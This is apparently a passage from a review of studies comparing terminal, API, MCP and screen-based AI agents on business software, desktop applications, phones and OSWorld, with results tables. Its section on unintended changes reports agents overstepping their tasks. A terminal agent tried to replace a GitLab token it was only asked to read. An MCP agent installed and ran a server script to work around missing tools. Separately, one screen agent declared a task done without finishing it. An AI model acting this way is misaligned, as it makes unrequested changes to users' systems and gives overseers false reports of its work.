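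The result also shows that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is not the main cause of the MCP agents' poor results, since `api_call` works in much the same way as an MCP tool. An MCP agent can do well if its tools cover the work. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) compared agents on shopping tasks, and MCP agents were among those that did better than an agent browsing the shops' pages. The agents with text interfaces scored 9 points higher on average on F1, which rewards finding the right products and leaving out the wrong ones.

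### How the terminal agents failed

In the terminal agent's ServiceNow runs with Sonnet, 97.3% of actions were `curl` commands, which send a request to a web address. The agent used the shell almost entirely to reach the API, which fits the result with the single tool.

Failed requests were about as common in successful runs as in unsuccessful ones, and the number of actions was similar. A few more failed runs than successful ones stopped almost at once, and a few failed runs passed 30 actions without making progress. The researchers conclude that the agent failed when it could not work out how to make progress, and that unreliable commands were not the main problem.

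In one example from ERPNext, the agent had to set up a customer so that staff could issue invoices without first creating a sales order. It saw that the field `so_required` was set to 0, took this to mean that no sales order was required, and left it alone. But the field's label is "Allow Sales Invoice Creation Without Sales Order", so the correct value was 1. No error appeared, because the agent had done nothing invalid. A person filling in the form would see the label, not the misleading field name.

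When the researchers gave the agent ERPNext's documentation, it learned that such a setting existed, looked up the field's label and completed the task. But documentation made little difference overall. With it, Sonnet's success rate fell from 72.7% to 71.8%, and Opus's rose from 78.7% to 79.2%.

On ServiceNow, documentation lowered Sonnet's score by 6.3 points. In one task, the agent had to order a laptop with certain software. Without documentation, it tried the API, found a request called `order_now` and placed the order in seven actions. With documentation, it spent 12 of its 19 actions searching and reading, then followed the official procedure of adding the item to a cart and checking out. The instructions were accurate, but that procedure dropped the software options, so the task failed.

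The researchers also tried splitting the work between a planner, which could view but not change anything, and an executor, which followed the plan. This raised Sonnet's success rate by about two percentage points but cost 43% more, and it made no difference overall with Opus.

### Notes the agents wrote for themselves

In another experiment, the terminal agent could keep a folder of notes between tasks, which it could search before a task and add to afterwards. Bechard and colleagues call these notes "skills", but they are mostly written instructions and warnings, not the prepared commands of a skill layer.

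| Platform | Success without notes | Success with notes | Cost without notes | Cost with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 73.6% | 77.0% | $0.78 | $0.44 |
| GitLab | 76.5% | 78.1% | $0.28 | $0.31 |
| ERPNext | 67.6% | 72.9% | $0.46 | $0.35 |

On ServiceNow, notes reduced the average cost by 43.7% because the agent did not have to rediscover the same facts. One task required a change request with its impact set to "Medium". Without notes, the agent searched twice for the code for "Medium", because ServiceNow stores it with a more general type of record. It then made a quoting error and had to resend the request. With notes that included the code and a warning about the quotation marks, it finished in five actions instead of eight.

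Notes brought little benefit on GitLab, where the model already seemed to know the API, and slightly raised the cost.

The size of the saving depends on the benchmark, because each type of ServiceNow task comes in ten versions and a note from one can help with the others. An office with repetitive work might see a similar benefit, but one with more varied requests would probably see less. The researchers ran the experiment once, with one model and one order of tasks. They did not give notes to the browser agent, so the experiment shows that a terminal agent can learn from earlier tasks, but not that it learns better than a browser agent would.

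### Reliability over repeated tasks

Researchers can also use the ten versions to measure how often an agent can handle a whole type of task. A company that automates laptop orders needs every order to be right, so an agent that succeeds four times out of five still needs supervision.

With Opus, the terminal agent completed 78.7% of the ServiceNow tasks by this measure, but it got all ten versions right for only 40.6% of the task types. With Sonnet, it did so for 9.1%. If Opus's failures had been spread evenly and independently over the task types, it would have got all ten right for only about 9% of them (0.787 to the tenth power). The actual 40.6% means that its failures were concentrated in certain types, which a company could leave to people.

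Whether the terminal agent or the browser agent was more consistent depended on the model. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent got all ten versions right for 45.5% of the types and the browser agent for 15.2%. With Gemini, the figures were 33.3% and 12.1%. The browser agent did better with Sonnet and Opus, by about 7 and 8 percentage points. The MCP agent did not get all ten versions of any type right with any model.

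The terminal agent was most consistent when it had to create something from clear instructions. It got all ten versions right for 69.4% of catalogue order types and 55.0% of form types, but for none of the task types that required it to read or calculate a value shown on the screen.

### Unintended changes

The verifiers checked whether the requested change had happened, but not whether the agent had changed anything else. An agent could create the right record, create a second one by mistake and still pass. The researchers therefore went through the requests in about 2,900 terminal runs and as many MCP runs, looking for changes that nobody had asked for.

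The terminal agent tried to change data an average of 3.30 times per task, compared with 1.23 for the MCP agent. Most of the difference came from retries, and the platforms rejected 31% of the terminal agent's attempts. Harm was rare. In 200 runs that each asked for a single new ServiceNow record, the terminal agent created a duplicate twice, and one of those runs counted as a success. It sent a request to change something in nine of the 465 runs that only asked for information (about 2%), compared with two of 466 for the MCP agent.

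The clearest example is a GitLab task that asked the agent to read a token, a kind of password for a news feed. With three of the four models, the terminal agent tried to replace the token instead. Replacing a token normally cuts off anything that still uses the old one, so this mistake could cause problems beyond the task.

Two percent is low for a test but could add up in a company that runs thousands of lookups a day. The audit counted the requests that agents sent, not the final state of the platform. It also left out the browser agent, because a click that submits a form looks the same in the record as a click that opens a menu. The audit therefore cannot compare how careful terminal agents and browser agents are.

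Narrow tools did not keep the MCP agent within safe limits either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, it had no tool for the data it needed, so it used another tool to install a script on the server and then ran it. This is harder to audit than a plain API request. Bechard and colleagues conclude that companies should limit the agent's account permissions, for example by giving it read-only access for lookups, rather than rely on restricting its commands. They did not test this, and in their own setup the terminal agent could read its login details.

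### Choices that may have affected the result

The researchers reasonably argue that their tasks don't favour the terminal, since they took most of them from benchmarks for web agents, but the way they scored and explained the tasks may have helped the terminal agent a little. In filtering tasks, and apparently in sorting tasks too, the agent could answer with a link to the correct list. The terminal agent's instructions for ServiceNow included a working example of how to write a filter and a sort order into a request, while the browser agent's instructions did not. Filtering and sorting make up 120 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks.

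A larger limitation is that the tasks were short. The terminal agents averaged about 8 to 13 actions per task and the browser agents about 11 to 20, and every task took place on a single platform in a single session. The study therefore would not show whether errors build up over long tasks, as the calculations in the previous section suggest they might. A full round of the main experiment cost about $8,650, including $6,115 for the browser agent, so the researchers repeated only parts of it. Success rates in those repeats varied by about two points or less.

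All eight researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells one of the three platforms and has a commercial interest in how companies use agents. Josh Bersin's *ServiceNow Bets Big on Enterprise AI With Vision of Managing Everything* (2026), an analyst's commentary, describes the company as wanting to own the "front door to every AI agent in your company". Advice to connect agents through a platform's API fits that plan. The terminal agent also did best relative to the browser agent on ServiceNow's own product, but this is more likely due to the many form and catalogue tasks there than to bias. The researchers have published their tasks, instructions and code, so others can check the results.

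All three platforms have an API that covers most of what users can do. The researchers say their claim depends on this, and they ask software companies to make everything users can do on the screen possible through the API. Even ServiceNow does not yet do this, as impersonation and Flow Designer show.

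## Matched comparisons on desktop and phone applications

Few desktop programs have APIs comparable to those of ServiceNow or GitLab. A terminal agent can edit a drawing or rename an audio track only if the program accepts scripts, saves its work in a format other software can read, or has commands written for agents. Researchers have differed in which of these methods they allow and in how they rank terminal agents against screenshot-based ones.

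### Screen agents against prepared commands

Zhou and colleagues took tasks from *OpenComputer*, a larger collection of desktop tasks with verifiers, keeping only the applications for which CLI-Anything already supplied a skill layer. The original instructions listed menus and buttons, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the outcome. They also removed tasks that made sense in only one interface and added others to balance the set.

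The screen agent received screenshots and could click, drag, scroll and type, but it was not allowed to open a terminal, a developer console or a macro editor, even with the mouse. The terminal agent could use the shell to look around and check its work, but it had to make every change through the prepared commands, so it was not allowed to edit a project file with Python, for example. If no suitable command existed, it was told to declare the task infeasible. These rules were part of the prompt, so the results may also depend on how strictly each model obeyed them.

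| Model | Screen agent | Time per task | Terminal agent | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 456 s | 24.3% | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 346 s | 24.3% | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 245 s | 25.2% | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | | 48.2% | 188 s |

The best screenshot-based agent completed 59.1% of the tasks, and the best terminal agent completed 48.2%. This gap understates the advantage of using screenshots, because the terminal agent had the newer model. When both agents used the same model, the screenshot-based agent led by 24 to 35 percentage points.

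The terminal agents were faster with all three of these models. But the averages include failed runs, and an agent that declares a task infeasible can stop early, which may explain part of the time saved.

GPT-5.5 scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the same prepared commands. It completed 17 of the 36 spreadsheet tasks from the terminal, while GPT-5.4 completed none. A better model could get much further with these commands, so they limited the weaker models less than one would infer from their scores.

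The results varied widely by type of work. The last column of the next table comes from a later experiment in which the researchers repaired the commands.

| Type of work | Tasks | Screen agent (GPT-5.4) | Terminal agent (GPT-5.5) | Terminal agent, repaired commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 51 | 47% | 55% | 67% |
| Audio | 49 | 73% | 43% | 82% |
| Notes and references | 49 | 43% | 22% | 82% |
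| CAD and 3D | 49 | 47% | 67% | 73% |
| Graphics debugging | 41 | 51% | 10% | 49% |
| Documents | 39 | 51% | 64% | 56% |
| Video and streaming | 38 | 61% | 61% | 87% |
| Spreadsheets | 36 | 61% | 47% | 42% |
| Presentations | 32 | 78% | 47% | 66% |
| Video calls | 20 | 70% | 50% | 95% |
| Game development | 19 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 17 | 88% | 35% | 35% |

The terminal agent did better at visual design. Many of those tasks require a diagram with certain shapes, labels and connections, which the program stores as structured text. One task was to draw a four-page diagram of a software system. Every terminal agent completed it by using commands to add the pages, shapes and connectors, while every screen agent failed. In the runs the researchers describe, the screen agents ran out of steps with only part of the diagram drawn.

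The result was the opposite for a task in Audacity, an audio editor, where agents had to add four chapter labels to a recording. All the screen agents did this through the menus, but all the terminal agents failed because the prepared commands did not reliably save labels in the project.

### How each kind of agent failed

The researchers assigned one main cause to each of 80 failed runs by the best agent of each kind. Missing or faulty commands caused 93.8% of the terminal agent's failures, and wrong default names or values caused the rest.

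A task in FreeCAD, a design program, illustrates the main cause. The agent had to change the labels of four objects in an existing file. It found the FreeCAD commands, but they crashed because they treated the file as one in CLI-Anything's own project format. The agent found no other permitted way to change the labels and declared the task infeasible.

The "missing command" category also includes cases where the agent guessed at something the commands did not reveal. One agent had to change Audacity's default sample format but found no command for preferences. It changed another setting with a plausible name and left the real one unchanged.

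One example of a wrong default reflects the verifier's design as much as the agent's behavior. The task was to add a sphere to a FreeCAD document, set its radius and label it "Planet". The agent added a sphere-like object but also used "Planet" as its internal name. The verifier looked for an object with the internal name "Sphere", which FreeCAD assigns when a person uses the menus, so all its checks on the sphere failed. A user might never have noticed the difference. Other instructions suited text-based agents better. One Zoom task named the settings to change in a configuration file, but the screen agent could reach those settings only through Zoom's menus.

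Of the screen agent's failures, 61.3% were procedural mistakes, such as doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too soon. The other 38.7% were failures to find the right menu or control. In some of these runs, the agent also did not check its final result. In one, it created three audio labels correctly, opened the export dialog and announced that it was done, but it had not exported the file.

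Zhou and colleagues tested on 176 tasks whether instructions help screen agents, by telling GPT-5.4 which menus to open, what to confirm and when to save. Its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task, although the average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds. The agent evidently had trouble following the procedure on the screen even when it was given the steps.

### Repairing the commands

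To measure how much the terminal agent lost through incomplete commands, the researchers went through every checkpoint that the verifiers could test, such as whether a label track exists. They used Codex with GPT-5.5 to compare each checkpoint with the code of the prepared commands. The commands could reliably produce the required result for only 37.6% of the checkpoints. (The agent's success rate was higher than this because the coverage figure counts every checkpoint once, no matter how many tasks use it.)

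Codex then wrote or fixed commands for the remaining checkpoints and tested them with the verifiers until they all passed. With the repaired commands, the GPT-5.5 terminal agent completed 69.3% of the tasks, up from 48.2%, and its average time fell from 188 to 163 seconds.

Zhou and colleagues call this an upper bound because Codex used the verifiers to make the repairs, so it could write commands to produce exactly what the test checked. A developer building commands for general use would not have that information and would leave out some needed operation. The 69.3% is also not directly comparable to the screen agent's 59.1%, because the screen agent was still using GPT-5.4.

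Supplying the missing commands removed about 41% of the terminal agents' failures on desktop software, reducing the number of failed tasks from 228 to 135. One prediction from the case for text and code was that it would remove most of them. The reduction is much smaller than one would expect if missing and faulty commands had caused 93.8% of the failures. Either that category was too broad, or many of the tasks had a second problem that appeared once the commands worked. The researchers warn that a command can work in a test without the agent choosing it, or combining it correctly with others, during a task.

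The terminal agent's score on web browsing stayed at 35% after the repairs, compared with 88% for the screen agent. The terminal agent also still trailed on spreadsheets and presentations. These results fit the prediction that some work would remain easier on the screen even with complete commands, though the web category has only 17 tasks.

### Similar tasks with a shell and Python

*OpenComputer*, which shares several researchers with the 440-task study, includes a smaller comparison with looser rules. The researchers began with 1,000 tasks in 33 applications and dropped applications whose tasks did not suit a command line, which left 343 tasks in 14 applications. The terminal agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, could use the CLI-Anything commands, but it could also run Bash commands and write Python scripts to change files directly.

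| Agent | Success rate | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Screen, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 288 s |
| Screen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 622 s |
| Terminal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.2% | 141 s |

With Sonnet, the screen agent scored 5.8 points higher but took more than four times as long. The gap is weak evidence that the screen is better, because if the two interfaces were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large on 343 tasks roughly one time in ten. Verifier errors add some uncertainty. In a separate check, the verifiers agreed with human judges on 113 of 120 runs, compared with 95 for an AI judge. The verifiers' seven disagreements are about 6% of runs, which is as large as the gap between the agents.

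The researchers conclude that seeing the screen helps even on tasks that an agent can do from a command line. The result is consistent with that, but they selected whole applications, and an application's suitability for the command line does not mean that its tasks favour it. The team had originally designed the tasks for screen agents, with instructions that described the steps on the screen. That probably gave the screen agent only a small advantage, because such instructions helped little in the 176-task experiment.

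### Phones

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* compared terminal agents and screen agents on simulated Android phones. The terminal agents used the Android Debug Bridge, which lets a developer send shell commands to a phone from a computer. These agents could not take screenshots, tap the screen or read a description of what was on it. To delete a video, for example, the terminal agent listed the folder, removed the file and listed the folder again. The screen agent needed seven steps to open the file manager, find the video and confirm the deletion.

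The researchers used two existing benchmarks, AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks, and MobileWorld, from which they took 117 tasks that are longer and often involve several apps. They added the 45 tasks mentioned earlier, which a language model generated to suit the command line and people then checked.

| Agent | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld | The 45 chosen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 69.3% | 43.2% | 33.3% |
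| Screen, MAI-UI-8B | 68.1% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Screen, Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.8% | 13.3% | 22.2% |
| Terminal, Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.8% | 51.9% | 68.9% |
| Terminal, GPT-5.3 Codex | 63.2% | 36.2% | 60.7% |
| Terminal, MiniMax M2.7 (mini-swe-agent) | 58.3% | not reported | 66.7% |

On the 45 tasks, every terminal agent beat every screen agent in all five categories. Terminal agents needed 10.7 steps on average, and screen agents needed 18.6. On the existing benchmarks, only the terminal agents with Claude models beat all three screen agents. (Sonnet 4.6, which is not in the table, scored 70.7% and 43.6%.) Other teams have published higher scores for screen agents, up to 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but the researchers could not reproduce them because the evaluation code is not public.

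The choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of two agents. GUI-Owl beat the MiniMax terminal agent by 11 points on AndroidWorld but lost to it by 33 points on the 45 new tasks. The new tasks show how far ahead a terminal agent can be on requests such as deleting every file of a certain type, finding the three largest categories of spending or identifying who sent a text during yesterday's meetings. They therefore cannot show which kind of agent is better on a phone in general. The screen agents did worst on tasks that combine information from several apps, such as the one about the text. None of them completed more than 11% of these tasks, while the terminal agents completed 26% to 48%.

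The Opus terminal agent leads GUI-Owl by 36 points on the 45 chosen tasks and by 2.5 points on AndroidWorld, so its overall lead depends on how often people request tasks like those 45. If one request in ten resembled them and the rest resembled AndroidWorld, it would lead by about 6 points.

The researchers can fairly reply that the existing benchmarks are also selective. Their designers built them around things people do by tapping, and so left out requests that are tedious or impossible on a touchscreen. Three phone users rated the new tasks for realism, and their ratings agreed closely. Still, neither set is a sample of what phone users want. One new task, listing the apps allowed to use the phone's location, is categorized as "hidden device state", although Android's settings menu has such a list.

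The results also call for caution because the study didn't test the same model with both interfaces. The best terminal agents ran on leading commercial models, while the screen agents ran on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters that their developers had mostly trained for phone use. The researchers say they meant to change only the interface, but the models changed too.

Second, the terminal agents had access that an ordinary assistant would lack. They could write directly to apps' private databases, which Android normally closes to other software. On MobileWorld, they could also run commands on the servers behind some of the apps, and they were advised to prefer administrative routes that require no password. An assistant on a user's own phone could not change a shopping site's records this way.

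Even with this access, some tasks could not be done from the command line. Using a language model and feedback from the verifiers, the researchers found command-line solutions for 103 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 MobileWorld tasks, which three outside professionals then reviewed. Most of the other tasks required the agent to read a photographed receipt, draw freehand, take a picture or record sound. On the tasks with a command-line solution, Opus completed 80.9% in AndroidWorld and 60.1% in MobileWorld, so it also failed many tasks that were possible from the command line.

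For both kinds of agent, the most common problem in failed runs was not doing what the task specified. Screen agents also tended to repeat steps or stop too early. Terminal agents tended to take actions that did not match their reasoning, or to check the result poorly.

### Can missing commands be built automatically?

If prepared commands are the bottleneck, an AI system could write them. CLI-Anything attempts this for almost any program. Yang and colleagues wrote a standard procedure for a builder, usually a coding agent, to follow. The builder first looks for the part of the program that carries out its operations and the format in which it stores projects. It then matches menu actions to functions or file changes, groups them into commands, and connects the commands to the real program so that the program produces the final output. Finally, it writes tests and a guide to the commands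 for other agents.

CLI-Anything's main example is Blender, a 3D graphics program that already accepts Python scripts. The CLI-Anything version has 53 public commands for objects, materials, cameras, lights and so on. Each command changes a text description of the scene, which the software later turns into a Python script and runs in Blender. The agent can read this description, compare versions and undo changes, none of which is easy with Blender's own binary files.

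This design has a weakness for everyday work, where the user usually has an existing file. An agent that keeps its work in a separate format needs a dependable way to read the original, and the FreeCAD failure described above happened because the commands had no such way. The commands can also omit many of an application's features. Those for Blender include eight of its dozens of modifier types (adjustable effects such as rounding an object's edges).

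The card game *Slay the Spire II* required much more work. The bridge inside the game reads its current state and sometimes presses its internal buttons, which gives an agent 28 commands to call from outside. Commands are therefore possible even for difficult software, but the bridge needed access to the game's internals, which many companies would not give.

Yang and colleagues report 65 sets of commands in their catalogue, plus 18 from other developers, but no success rates. The best evidence on quality comes from other researchers and is not encouraging. This evidence includes the 37.6% coverage and a test on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, reported in *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026). In that test, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 17.4% of the tasks with CLI-Anything and 68.5% by writing code for each application's developer interface. A task counted as complete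 if any of three attempts succeeded.

Wu and colleagues tested a rival system, ANIS, which also builds commands automatically. It searches the running application for operations and keeps only those whose effect it can confirm in the saved file. Where possible, it pairs each command that changes something with one that reads it back. With these basic commands, the agent completed 72.3% of the tasks and used about 73% fewer tokens than with the developer interface. Combining basic commands into additional ones that accomplish whole goals raised the completion rate to 74.5%.

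Zhou and colleagues left open whether software could build good commands without seeing the verifiers. This study suggests that it can, at least for programs that already have a good developer interface. But that interface alone gave 68.5%, so the new commands mainly made the work cheaper. The study did not test a screen agent, so it does not show whether an agent using these commands would beat one.

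The same researchers also found that ordinary updates to an application can help agents. They gave two models the same tasks in four releases of each of six programs, and both models did better with the newest release than with the oldest in all six. In QGIS, a mapping program, success rose by about 30 points with both models. One task was to colour a map of countries by income in equal steps. In the old release, the agent had to work out eleven ranges and build each one, and it failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single operation for this, and the agent finished in 11 turns.

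In *ASIL*, Xie and Chen (2026) present a system that describes the state of any application in the same structured text format and offers actions such as setting a value or modifying a file. They looked for the most direct way to access each of 15 applications, and used files for six, the program's own scripts for four and a service or API for five. In a spreadsheet, the agent sees every cell labelled with an address such as `Sheet1!A1` and can change many cells in one action.

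On 380 tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 81.6% through ASIL and 6.6% as a screen agent, although the screen agent could take 50 steps and the ASIL agent only 15. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the paper reports 81.2% through ASIL and 26.6% as a screen agent. The 81.2% appears to include partial credit, since no whole number of tasks out of 380 gives that percentage, while the 26.6% counts only fully completed tasks. With partial credit, the screen agent scored 30.3%.

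These gaps are far larger than in any other study here, and the screen agents' scores are suspiciously low. On 60 easier tasks that Xie and Chen chose to resemble OSWorld, the GPT-5.4 screen agent completed 15.0%. Its published score on the verified version of OSWorld is 75.0%. The two sets of tasks are only roughly matched in difficulty, but a 60-point difference suggests that something in the setup lowered this agent's score. Sonnet completed 53.3% of the same 60 tasks.

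Unlike the screen agents, the ASIL agents also had hints in their prompts, derived from the verifier, about what would count as success. On 30 tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 29 with the hints and 26 without them, a difference too small to explain a gap of 75 points. Xie and Chen acknowledge the hints and do not claim that their main result isolates the effect of the interface.

A fairer test, without hints, compared ASIL with text interfaces the applications already had. On 60 tasks in LibreOffice, an office suite, ASIL beat the suite's own programming interface by 28 to 38 points. On 20 tasks in the diagram editor draw.io, ASIL tied with the existing MCP tools when the agent used GPT-5.4 and did worse than them when it used Sonnet. The LibreOffice result contrasts with the ServiceNow study, in which agents did very well with unrestricted API requests, and suggests that full access is not enough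 if the interface is hard to use.

To build these interfaces, people had to work out how to access each application, review the description used to generate the interface, and write any special connections. For Gitea, a platform for software projects, they wrote and reviewed a 97-line description of the API. GPT-5.4 then turned that description into a working two-action interface in 25 seconds, with one request. The method does not work for closed programs with unreadable files and no scripting or service interface.

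It also did badly on photo editing. In a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4 fully completed none of the 24 that used GIMP, an image editor. Screenshots did not help in a separate test on 44 GIMP tasks, where the average partial score was 44.1% without them and 43.7% with them. The agent apparently lacked suitable actions for changing what it saw.

Builders now tend to write new commands only as a last resort. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to prepare 16 desktop applications. The agent first looks for command-line tools that the program already has, then wraps any scripting interface, and generates new commands in the style of CLI-Anything only if these are insufficient. The system also refreshes the program's window after a command changes a file, so that the screen doesn't show an outdated version. Shi and colleagues built the system to train hybrid agents,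 so they do not report how well the commands work without the screen.

### How far the rules explain the rankings

| Study | What the screen agent had | What the text agent had | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Screen only | Prepared commands only | Screen ahead by 24–35 points, same model |
| *OpenComputer* | Screen | Prepared commands, Bash and Python | Screen ahead by 6 points, same model |
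| *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* | Touchscreen only, smaller models | Shell and direct database access | Best text agent ahead by 3 and 9 points on existing benchmarks |
| Xie and Chen | Screen only, no hints | Purpose-built actions and hints | Text ahead by 75 points with GPT-5.4 |

The first two studies both tested Sonnet 4.6, so their results give a rough estimate of how much the ban on scripts lowered the terminal agent's score. As a screen agent, Sonnet 4.6 scored 24 points higher on the 343 tasks than on the 440, presumably because the 343 were easier. As a terminal agent, it scored 42 points higher. If the easier tasks helped both agents equally, allowing scripts added the other 18 points, or about three quarters of the original gap between the agents. The two studies used different applications and instructions, so the true share could be quite different.

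Agents can also close the gap without an open shell. The ASIL agents used a fixed set of actions, as did the terminal agents in the 440-task study, but Xie and Chen designed the actions, tasks and verifiers together, so the actions were likely to cover what the tasks required. The repaired commands had the same advantage. The results of these studies therefore vary widely mostly because the available commands fitted the tasks better in some studies than in others. Weak screen agents added to the difference on phones and in the ASIL study.

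The rules explain only part of the difference. With complete commands, the terminal agent still scored far lower on web tasks, and Sonnet still scored six points lower with Python than it did on the screen. *OpenComputer* gives only overall scores for the Sonnet comparison, so it does not show which kinds of work made up those six points.

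## Terminal agents tested on general computer tasks

In most desktop comparisons, researchers decided in advance which commands a terminal agent could use. A less restrictive test is to install an ordinary coding agent on a computer, give it tasks from a benchmark for screen agents and let it choose how to do them. The score then depends less on the quality of the prepared commands and more on whether the verifiers accept tasks completed in unexpected ways.

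### Coding agents on OSWorld

*Towards Universal Digital Agents* describes a May 2026 test of Codex and Claude Code on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. The tasks are short jobs in common programs, such as adding page numbers to a document or exporting a spreadsheet. The researchers installed the agents in the benchmark's virtual machines and gave them each task as written, with no special instructions for controlling the screen.

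| Model | Screen agent | Terminal agent | Terminal agent after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% (Codex) | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% (Claude Code) | 68.5% |

The terminal agents' raw scores were 25 and 28 points below the published scores of the same models as screen agents. The researchers then audited the terminal runs and changed a net of nearly two in five recorded failures to passes, which narrowed the gaps to about 7 and 10 points.

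Some correction is reasonable, because OSWorld's verifiers often check for the exact state that using the application would produce. A user who wants the blank cells in a spreadsheet filled in gets the same result whether the agent clicks or runs a script. For other tasks, the result is what appears on the screen. In one, the agent must show the rental cars available at Boston's airport on the website that is already open. A terminal agent that finds the cars and prints a list has been helpful but has not quite done the task. An auditor has to decide such cases one by one, and generous decisions favor the terminal agent.

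The bigger problem is that the post gives audited scores only for the terminal agents, although faulty verifiers can lower screen agents' scores too. The 71.8% and the 78.7% therefore come from different scoring rules.

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran OSWorld with GPT-5.5 as a terminal agent and as a screen agent, and judged both by the same rule. The terminal agent ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. It never saw the screen, but it could control the browser by script. A second copy of GPT-5.5 acted as judge. It had the benchmark's own criteria and could inspect the virtual machine, and it passed a run only if it found concrete evidence that the agent had achieved what the user wanted, by any route. The researchers also reviewed the judge's reasoning by hand.

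| Application | Terminal agent | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 82.6% | 72.7% |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4% | 82.6% |
| VLC (media player) | 76.5% | 70.6% |
| Chrome | 72.5% | 70.2% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5% | 89.4% |
| Operating system | 70.8% | 69.6% |
| Several applications | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3% | 78.6% |
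| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3% | 87.0% |
| **All tasks** | **79.1%** | **77.3%** |

The two agents are effectively tied overall, because the terminal agent leads by only six or seven tasks and a known bias in the judge could account for them. About 8% of OSWorld tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent should respond by saying so. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could miss a screen agent's refusal if it appeared only on the screen. Most rows of the table also contain few tasks. The 15-point lead in GIMP is about four tasks. The Thunderbird scores are consistent with 11 passes out of 15 for the terminal agent and 11 out of 14 for the screen agent, so that difference may come from one missing run.

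With the same model and the same judge, an agent that could not see the screen did as well on a screen benchmark as one that could, and took about half as many steps. It also scored seven points higher than Codex did after the earlier audit, but the harness, instructions and judging all differed between those two tests, so any of them could explain the gap.

### When the verifier is wrong

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models labeled every run, then two groups of people labeled all the runs the models disagreed on and a sample of the rest. The benchmarks were wrong in 15.3% of the runs. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, like one in OSWorld that asked for the battery level on a machine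 with no battery.

The rate for OSWorld was 17.5%, or 10 of 57 runs. If the same share of GPT-5.5's failures as a screen agent were grading mistakes, its corrected score would be about 82%, and the gap to the audited Codex score would be 11 points instead of 7. That estimate is rough because the sample is small and came from other agents. But the audit of the terminal agents overturned failures at twice this rate, which suggests OSWorld's verifiers are more likely to wrongly fail terminal agents.

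Repairs to the benchmark may be part of the reason. XLANG Lab, the research group that maintains OSWorld, fixed many tasks and verifiers in 2025 with help from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Simular. These companies build screen agents, so they were probably most likely to notice errors that affected screen agents.

Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs marked as failures on WorkArena, the source of the ServiceNow tasks in the business software comparison. WorkArena checks specific records and fields, which look the same however the agent filled them in. On WebArena, the source of the GitLab tasks, 5 of 23 failure verdicts were wrong.

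Verifiers can also pass work that should fail, which Dong and colleagues did not study. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task in which the user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit". The verifier only checks that the zoom level has fallen, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. In GIMP, OSWorld's verifier accepted some edits that had not changed the image, and Li and colleagues' judge rejected them. Their judge could correct both wrong passes and wrong failures, and it gave the screen agent 77.3%, close to the published 78.7%, so the two kinds of error may roughly cancel out for screen agents.

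Some bad verdicts come from the task rather than the verifier. Epoch AI considers about 10% of OSWorld tasks seriously flawed, and many others ambiguous. One asks the agent to "align" text boxes on three slides, and the two reviewers at first disagreed about whether this meant moving the boxes or the text inside them. An agent can lose a point on such a task whether it uses a terminal or screenshots.

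### Tests written for the terminal

Tasks borrowed from tests of screenshot-based agents may miss things that people would ask a terminal agent to do. *TUA-Bench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 tasks written for terminal agents. They cover routine digital chores and scientific work, and specialists helped design the scientific tasks. Each task runs in a real terminal, and a program scores the result. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, scored 65.8%.

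A blog post for Codex users, *TUA-Bench and the General-Purpose Terminal Agent* (2026), breaks the tasks down by family:

| Family | Tasks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 46 | Resize a chart in a spreadsheet, reformat a table in a document |
| Web and information | 22 | Find current data online, summarize search results |
| System and software | 20 | Configure a service, read through logs |
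| Science and engineering | 20 | Simulate a fluid, process microscope images |
| Multimedia and design | 12 | Edit pictures, process audio |

According to the post, office work was the hardest family of tasks. No agent could reliably resize charts, change slide layouts or handle certain spreadsheet formulas in a version of LibreOffice without a window. On several tasks, every combination of model and harness failed. In the OSWorld rerun, by contrast, a terminal agent passed about 90% of the spreadsheet and slide tasks, probably because they were easier. OSWorld's tasks are mostly small edits, and the median task takes a person only six actions.

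The harness mattered less here than in the programming tests described earlier. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% with Codex and 60.1% with Terminus-2, a much plainer harness. The difference is five or six tasks. Raising Opus 4.8 from high to maximum reasoning added 2.3 points and nearly doubled its token use.

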